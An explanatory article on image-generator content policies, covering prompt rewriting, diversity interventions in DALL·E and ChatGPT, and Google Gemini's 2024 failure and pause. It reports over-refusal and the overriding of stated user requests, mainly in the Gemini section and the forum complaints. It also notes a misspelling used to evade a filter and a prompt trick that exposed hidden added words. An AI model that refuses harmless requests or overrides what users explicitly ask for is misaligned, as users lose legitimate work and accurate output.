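# Public Backlash and the Content Policies of AI Image Generators

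## How an image generator decides whom to draw and what to refuse

An AI image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. It uses a statistical model, which a company trains on a very large number of pictures, many paired with text, until it can produce a plausible picture for combinations of words that never occurred together in the training material. Most people use these generators through general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, or through specialised services such as Midjourney. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), a product announcement of 4 November. Two months earlier the figure was more than 3 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

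Every company that runs an image generator has a content policy, which consists of rules on what the generator may draw and the technical controls that enforce them. A refusal occurs when a model or filter blocks a request and the user gets no image. The company must also decide who appears when the user doesn't specify. The prompt "a firefighter" doesn't mention sex or race, but the person in the picture will appear to have both. A prompt that leaves a visible trait open is underspecified, and whatever the generator draws for that trait is its default.

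Image generators have angered the public since 2022, both by what they draw by default and by what they refuse. Critics have objected to pictures that repeat stereotypes, clumsy attempts to correct those stereotypes, refusals of harmless requests, and fake sexual or deceptive pictures of real people. Companies responded by changing their systems, and sometimes reversed the changes within two years. A change can end a complaint without bringing the images and refusals closer to what users wanted.

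### One request, from prompt to picture

When someone types "a doctor talking to a patient" into ChatGPT, the request passes through a safety stack, a sequence of checks on the prompt, any uploaded image and the finished image. This section uses the stack in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, as its example. A system card is a company's description of a model's risks, tests and safeguards at release. Images 2.6 has since become the newest version, and its card is listed in *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of system cards.

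Before the text reaches the image model, a language model, which is a system that reads and writes text, checks whether the request violates policy. A request that fails goes no further. This arrangement is recent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) documents the previous version, which used safety classifiers, models that sort their input into fixed categories such as "sexual" or "violent". A language model can in principle take more account of context, which matters because harmless and harmful requests share so much vocabulary. For example, "A surgeon treating a gunshot wound" has words in common with a request for gore. Blocking it would be an over-refusal, the refusal of a request that the policy was not meant to forbid or that poses no real risk.

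The request for a doctor and a patient should pass, and what happens to its wording next depends on how it came in. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for software developers, describes two routes. A developer can send a prompt straight to the image model, or can talk to a chat model that calls the image model as a tool. The second route adds a step called prompt rewriting, in which the system changes or expands the user's words before they reach the image model. A companion page, also titled *Image generation*, gives an example in which the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging "an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which the original wording left slightly ambiguous, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style should be warm.

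OpenAI says it rewrites prompts to improve performance, and short prompts do leave many details unspecified. But rewriting can also determine what the people in an image look like. A chat model might turn the doctor prompt into "a woman in her forties in a white coat explains a scan to an elderly man" (an invented example), which would fix the sex and age of both figures before the image model started. Companies have also used rewriting for diversity interventions, which are techniques for making the people in generated images more varied than the model's default. When such an intervention adds variety that the user did not want or that the subject rules out, the fault lies in the rewritten prompt, not in how the image model rendered it. Developers can read the new wording in a field called `revised_prompt`, but someone who sees only the picture can't tell whether a trait came from the rewriting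 or from the image model. The Images 2.5 card contains nothing on rewriting or demographic defaults, so a reader who relied on it alone would not learn that rewriting may have determined the doctor's traits.

A second check comes before generation. OpenAI checks all the text and images that go into the image tool with what it calls a safety reasoning model, which it trained to reason about a prompt's intent and the company's content policies. When a request comes through chat, that text should be the rewritten prompt, though OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

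The plain doctor prompt has no uploaded image to examine. If the user had attached a photograph of her own doctor, the monitor would have had to check that too. A portrait of a physician is harmless, and so is a request for a man asleep at a desk beside an empty bottle, but the two together could make a damaging fake. The 2.5 stack therefore analyzes the prompt and uploaded image together to detect malicious edits. No filter can determine from the pixels whether the person consented. An opt-out rule lets the system depict a person until that person objects, while an opt-in rule requires the person's agreement first.

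The image model then draws the picture. DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier generator, was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the generator built into ChatGPT in 2025 as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. The training data affects whom the model draws as a doctor more than the design does. If most of the pictures that the model associates with "doctor" show white men, it will probably draw a white man when the prompt doesn't specify, even if nobody at the company chose that result. OpenAI trained the 2.5 models on material from the public internet, partner companies, users and human trainers, and filtered it to reduce personal information and explicit content. The filtering that the card describes is for privacy and safety, so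 it can leave a stereotyped default in place.

The image model itself can also soften a request. Images 2.0 has a "thinking mode", which reasons about the prompt before drawing, and OpenAI trained it to turn a request that violates policy into a safe one. When OpenAI ran prompts written to provoke violations, 22.0 percent of the images from the ordinary mode broke the rules, compared with 6.7 percent from the thinking mode. In some cases the user presumably received a tamer picture than requested. Counts of refusals, as defined above, omit these cases because the user still receives an image.

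Finally the monitor examines the finished picture and blocks it if it violates policy. A check at this end is necessary because the image model supplies so many details that the prompt never mentioned. OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in ordinary mode gives an idea of how the layers overlap. Out of 3,112 images, an automated grader judged 685 to be in violation. The image check caught 598 of these and the prompt check 529, with much duplication: 60 fell to the prompt check alone and 129 to the image check alone. Both missed 27. Those 27 are the harmful images that pass every check, and they are the source of a very different complaint from the one about refusals. (In the corresponding test of Images 2.5, roughly one hostile prompt in a hundred ended with an unsafe image on the screen.)

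The output check can also block too much. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users complained that the system blocked innocuous requests sent from developers' software, though ChatGPT drew the same things. One user's examples were a woman getting ready for a party and two women whispering secrets. Another posted the error message for a scene of a television aerobics class, whose prompt included the word "non-sexual". The message listed the stage of the block as "output" and the category as "sexual", which means the prompt had passed and the system had blocked the finished picture. These few complaints from annoyed customers don't establish how often this happens, but they illustrate why over-refusals are hard to dispute. Because users never see the blocked picture, they can't tell whether the filter misjudged an innocent image or the image model drew something indecent.

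When a company makes these filters stricter, they block more harmful images but also more harmless ones. At OpenAI's volume, a filter that wrongly blocked one harmless image in a thousand (again an invented figure) would block about half a million harmless requests a day. If one image in a million were harmful and got through, that would be more than 500 a day, and a single one can be enough to cause a scandal.

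Some controls operate after the picture has been generated, so they do not affect whom it depicts. OpenAI attaches provenance data and an invisible watermark to each image so that others can identify it as AI-made. For biological risks, the card also describes how OpenAI reviews some activity later and suspends accounts where it finds continuing misuse.

### Why an open prompt has no neutral answer

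A picture of a doctor usually has to show the doctor's sex, which a sentence can leave unstated. The generator could draw the doctor from behind or as a stick figure, but most users would consider that a failure, and skin and hair would often still show. Refusing to draw people at all is also a policy, but an unpopular one. Some default is therefore unavoidable, and the dispute is about what it should match.

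When a prompt doesn't specify whom to draw, an image generator could match the mix of people in its training data, match the real population, or draw each group equally often. Suppose women are 40 percent of a country's doctors but only 25 percent of the people labelled "doctor" in the training pictures. If a user asks for 100 separate pictures of a doctor, the first approach would produce about 25 women, the second 40, and the third 50.

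| Target for the default | Women among 100 doctors | Objection it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | 25 | The generator repeats the bias of its sources |
| The real population | 40 | The generator reinforces present inequalities |
| An even spread | 50 | The generator misrepresents the profession |

A model left alone may not produce even the top row. If it always drew the most typical doctor in its training data, it would produce 100 men, because most of the doctors there are men. To produce 25 women, it has to reproduce the variety in the data as well as the most common case.

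Even matching the real population, which sounds like the factual option, requires someone to choose which population. For a picture of a doctor, the choices include doctors in the invented country, doctors worldwide, and doctors where the user lives. The user may also be illustrating a story set in 1900. The company would need reliable figures for every occupation and trait, and to know where and when each scene takes place.

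An even spread needs no population statistics, but it depends on how many groups the company recognises. Two sexes get half the pictures each, while ethnic groups get a third each if the company recognises three and a sixth each if it recognises six, whatever their actual numbers. If one group makes up 5 percent of the invented country, an even spread over three groups would show its members in about 33 pictures out of 100, nearly seven times their share. Some viewers would welcome that as overdue visibility. Others would say, with some justification, that it is not what the country looks like. An even spread can also be factually wrong when the prompt implies a particular time or place.

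All three targets are proportions across many pictures, so they can't be met in the single picture most users want. Small samples are also poor evidence of which target a company has chosen. If women appear in 40 percent of pictures of a doctor, five requests in a row will all produce men about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵). If women appear in 25 percent, that happens about 24 percent of the time, and with an even split, about 3 percent. Five male doctors in a row are therefore most likely under the training-data target but possible under all three, and so many people make pictures that someone will get that result every day.

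None of the targets is based on what the user wants. A woman who wants an illustration for her clinic's leaflet probably has a particular kind of doctor in mind, and a generator that matched the national statistics would still disappoint her much of the time. A clarifying question or a choice of several different pictures would serve her better than any fixed ratio, but both take time, and companies compete on speed.

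### The rule, the control and the behaviour

This section distinguishes between a company's written rules, the technical controls meant to enforce them, and the generator's observed behaviour. Companies publish their rules in usage policies and describe some of their controls in system cards. Users generally complain about the behaviour. Any of the three can change while another stays the same.

OpenAI has made one such change openly. When it offered its gpt-image-1 model to developers, it included a `moderation` setting with two values, `auto` for standard filtering and `low` for less restrictive filtering. The usage policies applied either way, so a developer who switched to `low` loosened the control without changing the rule. Moving from classifiers to a language model in the prompt check also changed the control. The 2.5 card presents that check as part of a stack built on the same foundations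 as before, with no new rule attached.

A generator's behaviour can change even when its rules and filters don't. For instance, a company may switch to an image model with different training data, which changes the kind of doctor the generator draws by default. Behaviour can also differ between two of a company's products at the same time, as the users on the developer forum found. And a company can announce a more permissive policy but keep refusing the same requests because nobody has adjusted the filters. It is therefore hard to infer what a generator now does from an announcement, or what the company intended from a screenshot.

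The distinction matters most for a visible fix, a change aimed at the particular output that drew complaint, which critics can check by repeating the prompt. Suppose newspapers report that a generator draws only male doctors, and the company adds an instruction to the rewriting step to vary the sex when a prompt mentions a doctor. Reporters try "a doctor" again and find women in half the pictures. But the company hasn't changed the training data or the image model, so someone who asks for "a surgeon" may still get a man nearly every time.

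## How complaints about stereotypes led companies to alter prompts

OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to a small group of users on 6 April 2022 and published a document called "Risks and Limitations" alongside it. In it, the company acknowledged that the model had inherited biases from its training data and gave examples. The prompt "CEO" produced only white-looking men in business suits, while "nurse" and "personal assistant" produced women. VICE's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* based its criticism on these examples, and America's Black Holocaust Museum's *No quick fix* repeats two more, in which "a builder" produced only men and "a flight attendant" produced only women.

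Critics had little other evidence because about 400 people could use the system at the time, some of them OpenAI's own employees and board members, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that nobody had a "great, foolproof answer" to bias, and that much of the work was being open with users about it. A spokesperson told VICE that the company would explore remedies such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), but three months later OpenAI changed the prompts instead.

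Image generators did show a gender skew, but not all in the same direction. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) found that when the prompt specified only a "person", 70 percent of DALL·E 2's pictures showed men, while 66 percent of those from the rival model Stable Diffusion showed women.

### Removing sexual images also removed women

OpenAI had made part of the problem worse by using classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images collected to train DALL·E 2. It set these filters to catch nearly everything objectionable, even if that meant losing many harmless pictures, because adding to what a model has learned is easier than removing something from it. The filters removed roughly 5 percent of the collection, and most of those images broke no rule.

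To see how the filtering affected results, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the full collection and the other on the filtered one. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy generated more men than women, and the second generated almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the collection may have shown women in sexualised settings more often than men, that the classifiers may have been biased, or both.

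Caption counts give a rough measure of the filters' effect. Filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. If the two words had been equally common beforehand, "woman" would have fallen from 50 to about 48 percent of their combined uses. An average shift that small can hardly explain why images of chief executives showed almost only men. The filters probably removed women much more heavily from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model exaggerated a slight imbalance.

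OpenAI's remedy was to make some of the remaining pictures count for more in training. It illustrated the idea with a collection that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, cats outnumber dogs two to one, and counting every dog picture twice restores the balance. For the real collection nobody had to choose the categories by hand. OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, and gave each picture this weight:

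weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

A picture with a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The company deliberately kept this classifier weak so that it would pick up the broad kinds of picture the filters had thinned out, rather than relearn the filters' own rule. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1 percent of their original values.

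Reweighting only restored the balance of the original data. The model trained on the full collection had already drawn more men as chief executives, and OpenAI treated that older bias as outside the scope of the work. Reweighting therefore made DALL·E 2's images reflect its training data more closely, which was what critics were complaining about.

### The July 2022 change

On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The technique worked "at the system level", outside the image model, and applied when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving race or gender. OpenAI said that biased images flagged by early users had helped it design and evaluate the change, and that the change and other improvements made it confident enough to invite more users.

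The announcement's only number came from an internal evaluation, in which users were "12x more likely" to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not publish the two rates behind this ratio, so the share of users who called the images diverse could have risen from 1 percent to 12 percent, or from 8 percent to 96 percent. OpenAI also did not say how many people took part, which prompts they saw or what counted as diverse.

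The evaluation, as OpenAI described it, also didn't measure whether users got the picture they wanted. A generator could do very well on it while ignoring half of each request, as long as it drew a varied crowd. The figure doesn't show whether the announced target was met either, since a set of pictures can look diverse without resembling the world's population.

Results changed for the prompts that critics had used. "CEO" gave almost exclusively white men before the update and a much more varied set afterwards, according to The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*. A later finding seems to conflict with this. *See how biased AI image models are*, a summary of research by Luccioni, Akiki, Mitchell and Jernite, reports that 97 percent of DALL·E 2's pictures for prompts like "CEO" or "director" showed white men. The two findings could both be right if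 the researchers generated their pictures before the update or in a way that bypassed it.

### How users found the added words

OpenAI had not explained the technique, but within hours users worked out that the company was adding words to their prompts rather than retraining the model. Offert and Phan (2022), in *A Sign That Spells*, recount how Andy Baio, a Twitter user, typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" on the day of the announcement. DALL·E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian".

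Ending a prompt with "a sign that says" can reveal a word that the system has appended. If the system appends "black" to a prompt about a teacher, the image model treats it as a description of the teacher, but after "a sign that says", the same word becomes the text on the sign. New Scientist reported in *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK", and that a pixel art version produced a woman with the word "FEMALE". Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated pictures rarely contained coherent text unless it was in the prompt, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

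An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified prompts that were "underspecified", adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI did not disclose the list of words, the share of prompts it altered or how it decided that a prompt was underspecified, and it refused to give the magazine access to run its own tests. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected that this secrecy left the public unable to judge the model.

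Other critics objected to the method. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called it "a sticking plaster". Offert and Phan wrote that OpenAI had fixed "the user" and not the model, and they considered the change mainly self-serving because it coincided with DALL·E 2's commercial launch. The timing is consistent with a commercial motive, but also with an ordinary wish to repair a product before selling it. Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Daily Beast that the change was a "band-aid" that left the bias inside the model, but that she preferred it to getting only white men, since the output is what people see.

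Fiesler's defence holds for the prompts that the technique covers, but the old defaults could return with other prompts. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri, Durmus and colleagues found a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features when they named an occupation. Subtler stereotypes, and stereotypes beyond race and gender, persisted. They suggested that OpenAI had concentrated on occupations because computer scientists had studied occupational bias the most. The news stories had also used occupation prompts, so the fix was visible to the public.

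### What a simple rule does to "a firefighter"

Suppose that a thousand people type "a firefighter" and that the image model, left alone, draws women in 10 percent of its pictures. The company adds a rule that appends "woman" to 30 percent of these prompts and "man" to another 30 percent. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Prompt that reaches the model | Requests | Pictures of women |
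|---|---|---|
| "a firefighter" | 400 | 40 |
| "a firefighter, woman" | 300 | 300 |
| "a firefighter, man" | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 |

The share of women rises from 10 to 34 percent. In general, the new share is (1 − *s*)*d* + *sw*, where *s* is the share of prompts that the rule alters, *d* is the model's default share of women and *w* is the share of added words that are "woman". The result is below half even though the rule adds "woman" and "man" equally often, because the 400 unaltered prompts still produce the default 10 percent. To reach 50 percent with the same 600 altered prompts, the rule would have to add "woman" to 460 and "man" to 140.

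Somebody therefore has to measure the default first, for each occupation and each new model. If the model draws women for 95 percent of flight attendants, the original rule lowers that to 68 percent. OpenAI's weights, based on the world's population, presumably made about half of the added gender words female. Outsiders could not calculate the resulting gender mix without knowing what share of prompts was altered.

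The table also assumes that every picture matches the word added to the prompt. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* reports that when a prompt specified a sex, DALL·E 2 showed the opposite one in 5 percent of pictures. At that rate, 15 of the "woman" prompts would produce men and 15 of the "man" prompts would produce women, so the total would stay at 340. Words for race were less reliable. "Black mail carrier" and "black crane operator" both produced pictures of white people.

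Getting the proportions right is the easier part. The harder part is recognising the prompts that the rule should leave alone, in whole or in part:

| Prompt | What the system has to recognise |
|---|---|
| "a female firefighter" | The user has stated the sex, though not the race |
| "my grandfather as a young firefighter" | "Grandfather" settles the sex, and only the user knows what he looked like |
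| "a London fire crew in 1890" | The time and place make some combinations very unlikely |
| "a firefighter's helmet on a bench" | There is no person in the picture |
| "a cartoon dog dressed as a firefighter" | The character is not human |
| "a firefighter holding a sign that says" | An added word will end up on the sign |

A list of words such as "female" and "Black" would catch the first prompt but few of the others. Recognizing most of those requires some understanding of the sentence and the world. If 200 in every thousand prompts containing "firefighter" are of these kinds and the rule doesn't distinguish them from the rest, it will alter about 120 of them. Some of those changes will be harmless because the added word happens to match what the user meant.

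### ChatGPT takes over the rewriting

In October 2023 OpenAI began using GPT-4 to turn vague requests in ChatGPT into detailed prompts for DALL·E 3. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) states that this step also enforced policy. ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and gave the people in a prompt "specific attributes", a practice OpenAI called grounding.

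In an early trial, the people DALL·E 3 depicted by default were mostly white, young and female. A rule adding more women, as DALL·E 2's critics might have wanted, would have made this new skew worse. OpenAI instead adjusted ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe people more diversely when the user hadn't specified their traits. It also loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent training images and relied more on narrow ones, partly because the broad filters had removed so many images of women.

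OpenAI tested several versions of the prompt rewriting and scored how well each matched its "idealized behavior", on a scale where only the differences between scores are meaningful. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the adjusted ones 64.0. Sending the prompt through a second language model as well raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience. That version achieved about a fifth of the improvement of the highest-scoring one. The evaluation of demographic bias looked at how ChatGPT changed the prompts, so it could show that a prompt included the word "Black" but not whether the image depicted a Black person.

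A language model can handle a sentence about a grandfather, but it makes other mistakes. One prompt in the card described tiny potato kings in a palace of golden potatoes, and the rewritten version placed "a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin" and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. OpenAI called this over-grounding. In another example, the word "Japanese" changed both an elderly man's ethnicity and the park behind him. Traits could also spread between people. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian but didn't specify the race of the violinist beside him, the violinist tended to look Asian too.

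OpenAI conceded that rewriting could alter a prompt's meaning and might not suit individual users, and that its chosen mix might not match the makeup of "every, or even any, specific culture". The system card disclosed far more than OpenAI had in 2022, but publishing it did not mean that users had consented to any particular change. In *DALLE*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user called it immoral to alter prompts without asking. Another linked to pictures for "Mario as a real Italian man" in which the system had apparently replaced the stated ethnicity. A third disputed that the system forced diversity and thought "no default ethnicity" was a better description. Tech Policy Press' *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"* describes hidden rewriting as an exercise of power over well-meaning users, but accepts that it can also hinder people who want to make misleading pictures of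 politicians.

Researchers have since begun testing for these failures. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) includes five prompts from viral posts about Google's Gemini, whose historically inaccurate pictures of people caused an outcry in 2024. It also includes five elaborate prompts from Civitai, a site where people share AI pictures and the prompts used to make them. These prompts test whether the LLM rewriting the prompt overrides details the user chose carefully.

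### Two techniques from 2026

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) also rewrites the prompt but adds checks. The system uses a purpose-built knowledge graph, a database of about 1,200 short linked facts covering stereotypes, their opposites and cultural practices. A typical entry might link "nurse" to "woman" and label the link a stereotype. For each prompt, the system retrieves the five most relevant entries, and GPT-4o uses them to write a new version, which it then scores for bias and inclusiveness. The system accepts the new version if that score reaches 0.75 and a separate measure of similarity to the original wording reaches 0.80. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

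When the user writes "a female nurse", the system must keep "female" and may vary only the other traits. This rule covers the first firefighter prompt in the table above. The prompt for the London crew of 1890 is harder because it states neither race nor sex. The similarity check is the main protection for that prompt, but a version with one added adjective might well pass it.

The test used 100 prompts about 50 occupations. One of its measures converts the racial mix in the pictures into an effective number of groups, which ranges from 1, if all the people fall into one of the face classifier's seven categories, to 7, if they are spread evenly over all of them.

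| Generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-2512 | 1.56 | 2.82 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| Zimage | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SD Lightning | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 | 3.19 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 3.97 | 3.52 |
| GPT-5-image | 3.97 | 3.52 |

Racial variety increased on the four generators that started with the least and decreased on the closed models from Google and OpenAI. The two OpenAI models have identical results on every measure, so they probably shouldn't count as separate tests. Age variety improved on the OpenAI models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *KG-FairDiff* attributes the setbacks partly to safety and diversity filters already built into some generators, which may conflict with the new wording. If so, an outside rewriter is least useful for the products that most people use. The paper concludes that bias fell consistently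 across all eight generators, but these figures don't support that. The study also has no comparison with GPT-4o rewriting prompts without the database, so it is unclear how much the database contributes.

The second technique changes the image model instead of the prompt, as critics of the 2022 "band-aid" had asked. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring each picture separately can't reward variety, because no single portrait shows every group, so they score sets of pictures. The program finds the best example of each group in the set and adds up the scores of those examples. Adding the first Indian firefighter to a set therefore raises the total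 much more than adding a fifth white one, which barely changes it.

If every picture falls clearly into one group, the expected score for a set of *k* pictures is the sum over the groups of 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, where *q* is the probability that a picture shows that group. Making a group slightly more likely raises this score at a rate of *k*(1 − *q*)^(*k*−1). With sets of five, the rate is about 4.07 for a group that appears in 5 percent of pictures and 0.13 for one that appears in 60 percent, so training favours the rare group about thirty times as strongly. With sets of one, the rate is the same for every group, so training does not push the model towards variety.

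Onoda and colleagues tested the method on two open-weight models, using 200 occupation prompts not used in training. Their Fairness Score is 1 when all groups are equally common and 0 when only one appears. The score for five racial groups, as judged by a classifier not used in training, rose from 0.49 to 0.77 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.39 to 0.58 on FLUX.1-dev. Image quality held steady. The retrained Stable Diffusion also avoided the potato kings' problem, adding no people to images for 80 prompts without them.

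Those scores pool the pictures from all the prompts, however, and a user sees the pictures from only one. On Stable Diffusion, the share of 16-picture batches for a single prompt that contained all five groups rose from 9 to 19 percent. If a generator drew the groups at random with equal probability, 86 percent of batches would contain all five. Much of the improvement in the scores must therefore come from pictures of different occupations over-representing different groups, which balances the total but still gives each user a fairly narrow choice.

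The method also needs access to the model's weights, so Google or OpenAI could apply it to their own generators but an outsider could not. Because it doesn't rewrite the prompt, no added word can appear on a sign in the image, but developers also have no rewritten prompt to inspect. In these experiments it aimed for an even spread across fixed categories, which Onoda and colleagues consider suitable for open prompts such as occupations, but not for prompts whose context implies a particular group.

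## Google Gemini in 2024: the failure, the pause and the return

In February 2024, Google released an image generator that varied the people it depicted by default but often could not recognise when a prompt's time or place already determined who should appear. Three weeks later, the company stopped Gemini, its AI assistant, from generating any images of people. Paying users waited six months for the feature to return, and everyone else waited longer.

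### Three weeks in February

On 1 February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot, then named Bard, using a diffusion model called Imagen 2 (*Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features*, 2024). Google's launch post, *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, described filters against pictures of named people and limits on violent, offensive and sexually explicit images, and reported "extensive adversarial testing". A week later Google renamed the chatbot Gemini.

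The complaints began on X with ordinary prompts. A former Google employee posted results for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman" and wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. The pictures appeared to show mostly or only people of colour, according to Robertson in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*. Other users then tried historical subjects. On 21 February one asked for a German "Solidier" of 1943, misspelled to get past Gemini's filters. The results seemed to show Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniform, according to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*. Quartz reported that a request for a "historically accurate" medieval British king produced rulers of several races, one of them a woman. Another user made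 a game of asking for a "Caucasian male" and had not yet got one, according to Morris (2024) in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

Google responded on X the same day, admitting "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" but saying that showing a wide range of people was generally good because people around the world use Gemini. Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead, wrote that the company would keep varying the people in images for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, and would adjust the system for historical prompts. The next morning, 22 February, Google paused all generation of images of people.

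Screenshots are weak evidence because they don't always show the whole exchange, and the Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the best-known pictures. Robertson tested Gemini on 21 February. The prompt "The Founding Fathers" returned almost only white men, contrary to the viral posts. "A US senator from the 1800s" returned what looked like Black and Native American women, although the first woman did not serve in the Senate until 1922. A colleague reproduced the pictures of German soldiers on a phone. "An American woman" produced a set including two white-looking women.

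Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates 'inaccuracies' in race* reports that the magazine could not reproduce the complaints about non-historical prompts, and that Gemini refused some journalists' requests for images of both Black and white people. The magazine may have tested too late, since Gemini was refusing all images when it tried on the Thursday morning. The historical errors were real. The claim that Gemini would never draw a white person was too strong, but users clearly had trouble getting it to do so.

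### Two faults with opposite effects

On 23 February, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of Google's search engine, published the fullest official account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). It described two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for a Black teacher in a classroom, a white veterinarian or people in a historical setting should get exactly what they asked for.

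When someone asked Gemini for a picture of a white man, the tuning fault could lead it to override the word "white" and produce the wrong picture, or its caution could lead it to decline the request. To people on X, both problems looked like the result of a single policy.

Raghavan did not say which component Google had tuned. It was probably a prompt rewriting step like the one OpenAI had used since DALL·E 2, and Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* describes it that way. Imagen 2's default output supports this inference. When Google later tested the model on 140 professions, 71 percent of the people it drew had skin tones among the three lightest of ten. A model with that tendency would probably not have drawn German soldiers as Black and Asian without instructions to do so. Gemini also described its senators as "diverse", a word the user had not typed.

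Solana's Pirate Wires article *Google's Culture of Fear* gives the only detailed description of how Gemini handled image requests. The article is openly hostile to Google's diversity programmes and relies on anonymous employees, and Google has not confirmed its account. According to the article, the chat model detected requests for pictures and passed them to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts. The smaller model turned "Show me an auto mechanic" into several descriptions, including an Asian mechanic, an African American woman and a Native American. The image model checked these descriptions for safety, generated the pictures and checked the results. Engineers had trained the smaller model on examples generated by a third model, which followed a diversity instruction several pages long.

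If that is right, the exceptions may have been lost because the small model learned from the examples and not from the long instruction itself. If most of the examples were about mechanics and dog walkers and few were about Vikings, the model would have learned to vary the people in historical images too, even though the instruction allowed exceptions for them.

Such a rule can look like a ban on white people without being one. Suppose the rewriting step picks one of six ethnic groups, including white, at random for each picture, and the user gets four pictures. (Google has not published its list or method.) A batch would contain no white person 48 percent of the time, or (5/6)⁴, so many people who ask for "an American woman" once would see none. Five such batches in a row would be much stronger evidence of a ban, since that would happen by chance less than 3 percent of the time. For a request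 for German soldiers in 1943, the same rule would almost always give a historically inaccurate batch, because all four pictures would show white men at most once in 1,296 tries.

Gemini's refusals to draw white people are harder to explain. Google may have trained Gemini to refuse using examples of hateful requests, and "white people" may have appeared in them so often that Gemini came to treat the phrase itself as a sign of a hateful request. An opinion column in UnHerd quotes a refusal on the grounds that a request for a white person "reinforces harmful stereotypes". According to the column, Gemini drew every other group without refusing, but other journalists had requests for Black people refused too.

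Some refusals may instead have been Google's first response to the criticism. On 21 February Gemini refused to draw Vikings for one Verge reporter but not for another, and it refused to draw German soldiers on a desktop computer but drew them on a phone. A hurried block that reached different versions of Gemini at different times would produce that pattern. The refusals also extended well beyond race. In Associated Press tests on 23 February, Gemini refused to make images of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square. By then the pause would have ruled out most pictures of crowds anyway, but one refusal instead cited the risk of misinformation or of trivialising "sensitive topics".

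On 26 February, Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to The Express Tribune's *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks*.

The following evening Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to the staff. Albergotti (2024) published the whole memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, and Google confirmed it. Pichai wrote that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias". Raghavan had not used the word "bias" about them. The memo covered text as well as pictures, since Gemini had also given answers that likened Elon Musk's influence on society to Adolf Hitler's. Pichai promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes and more thorough testing, but did not say what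 had caused the failure or when the feature would return.

### Bias, bad execution, haste or politics

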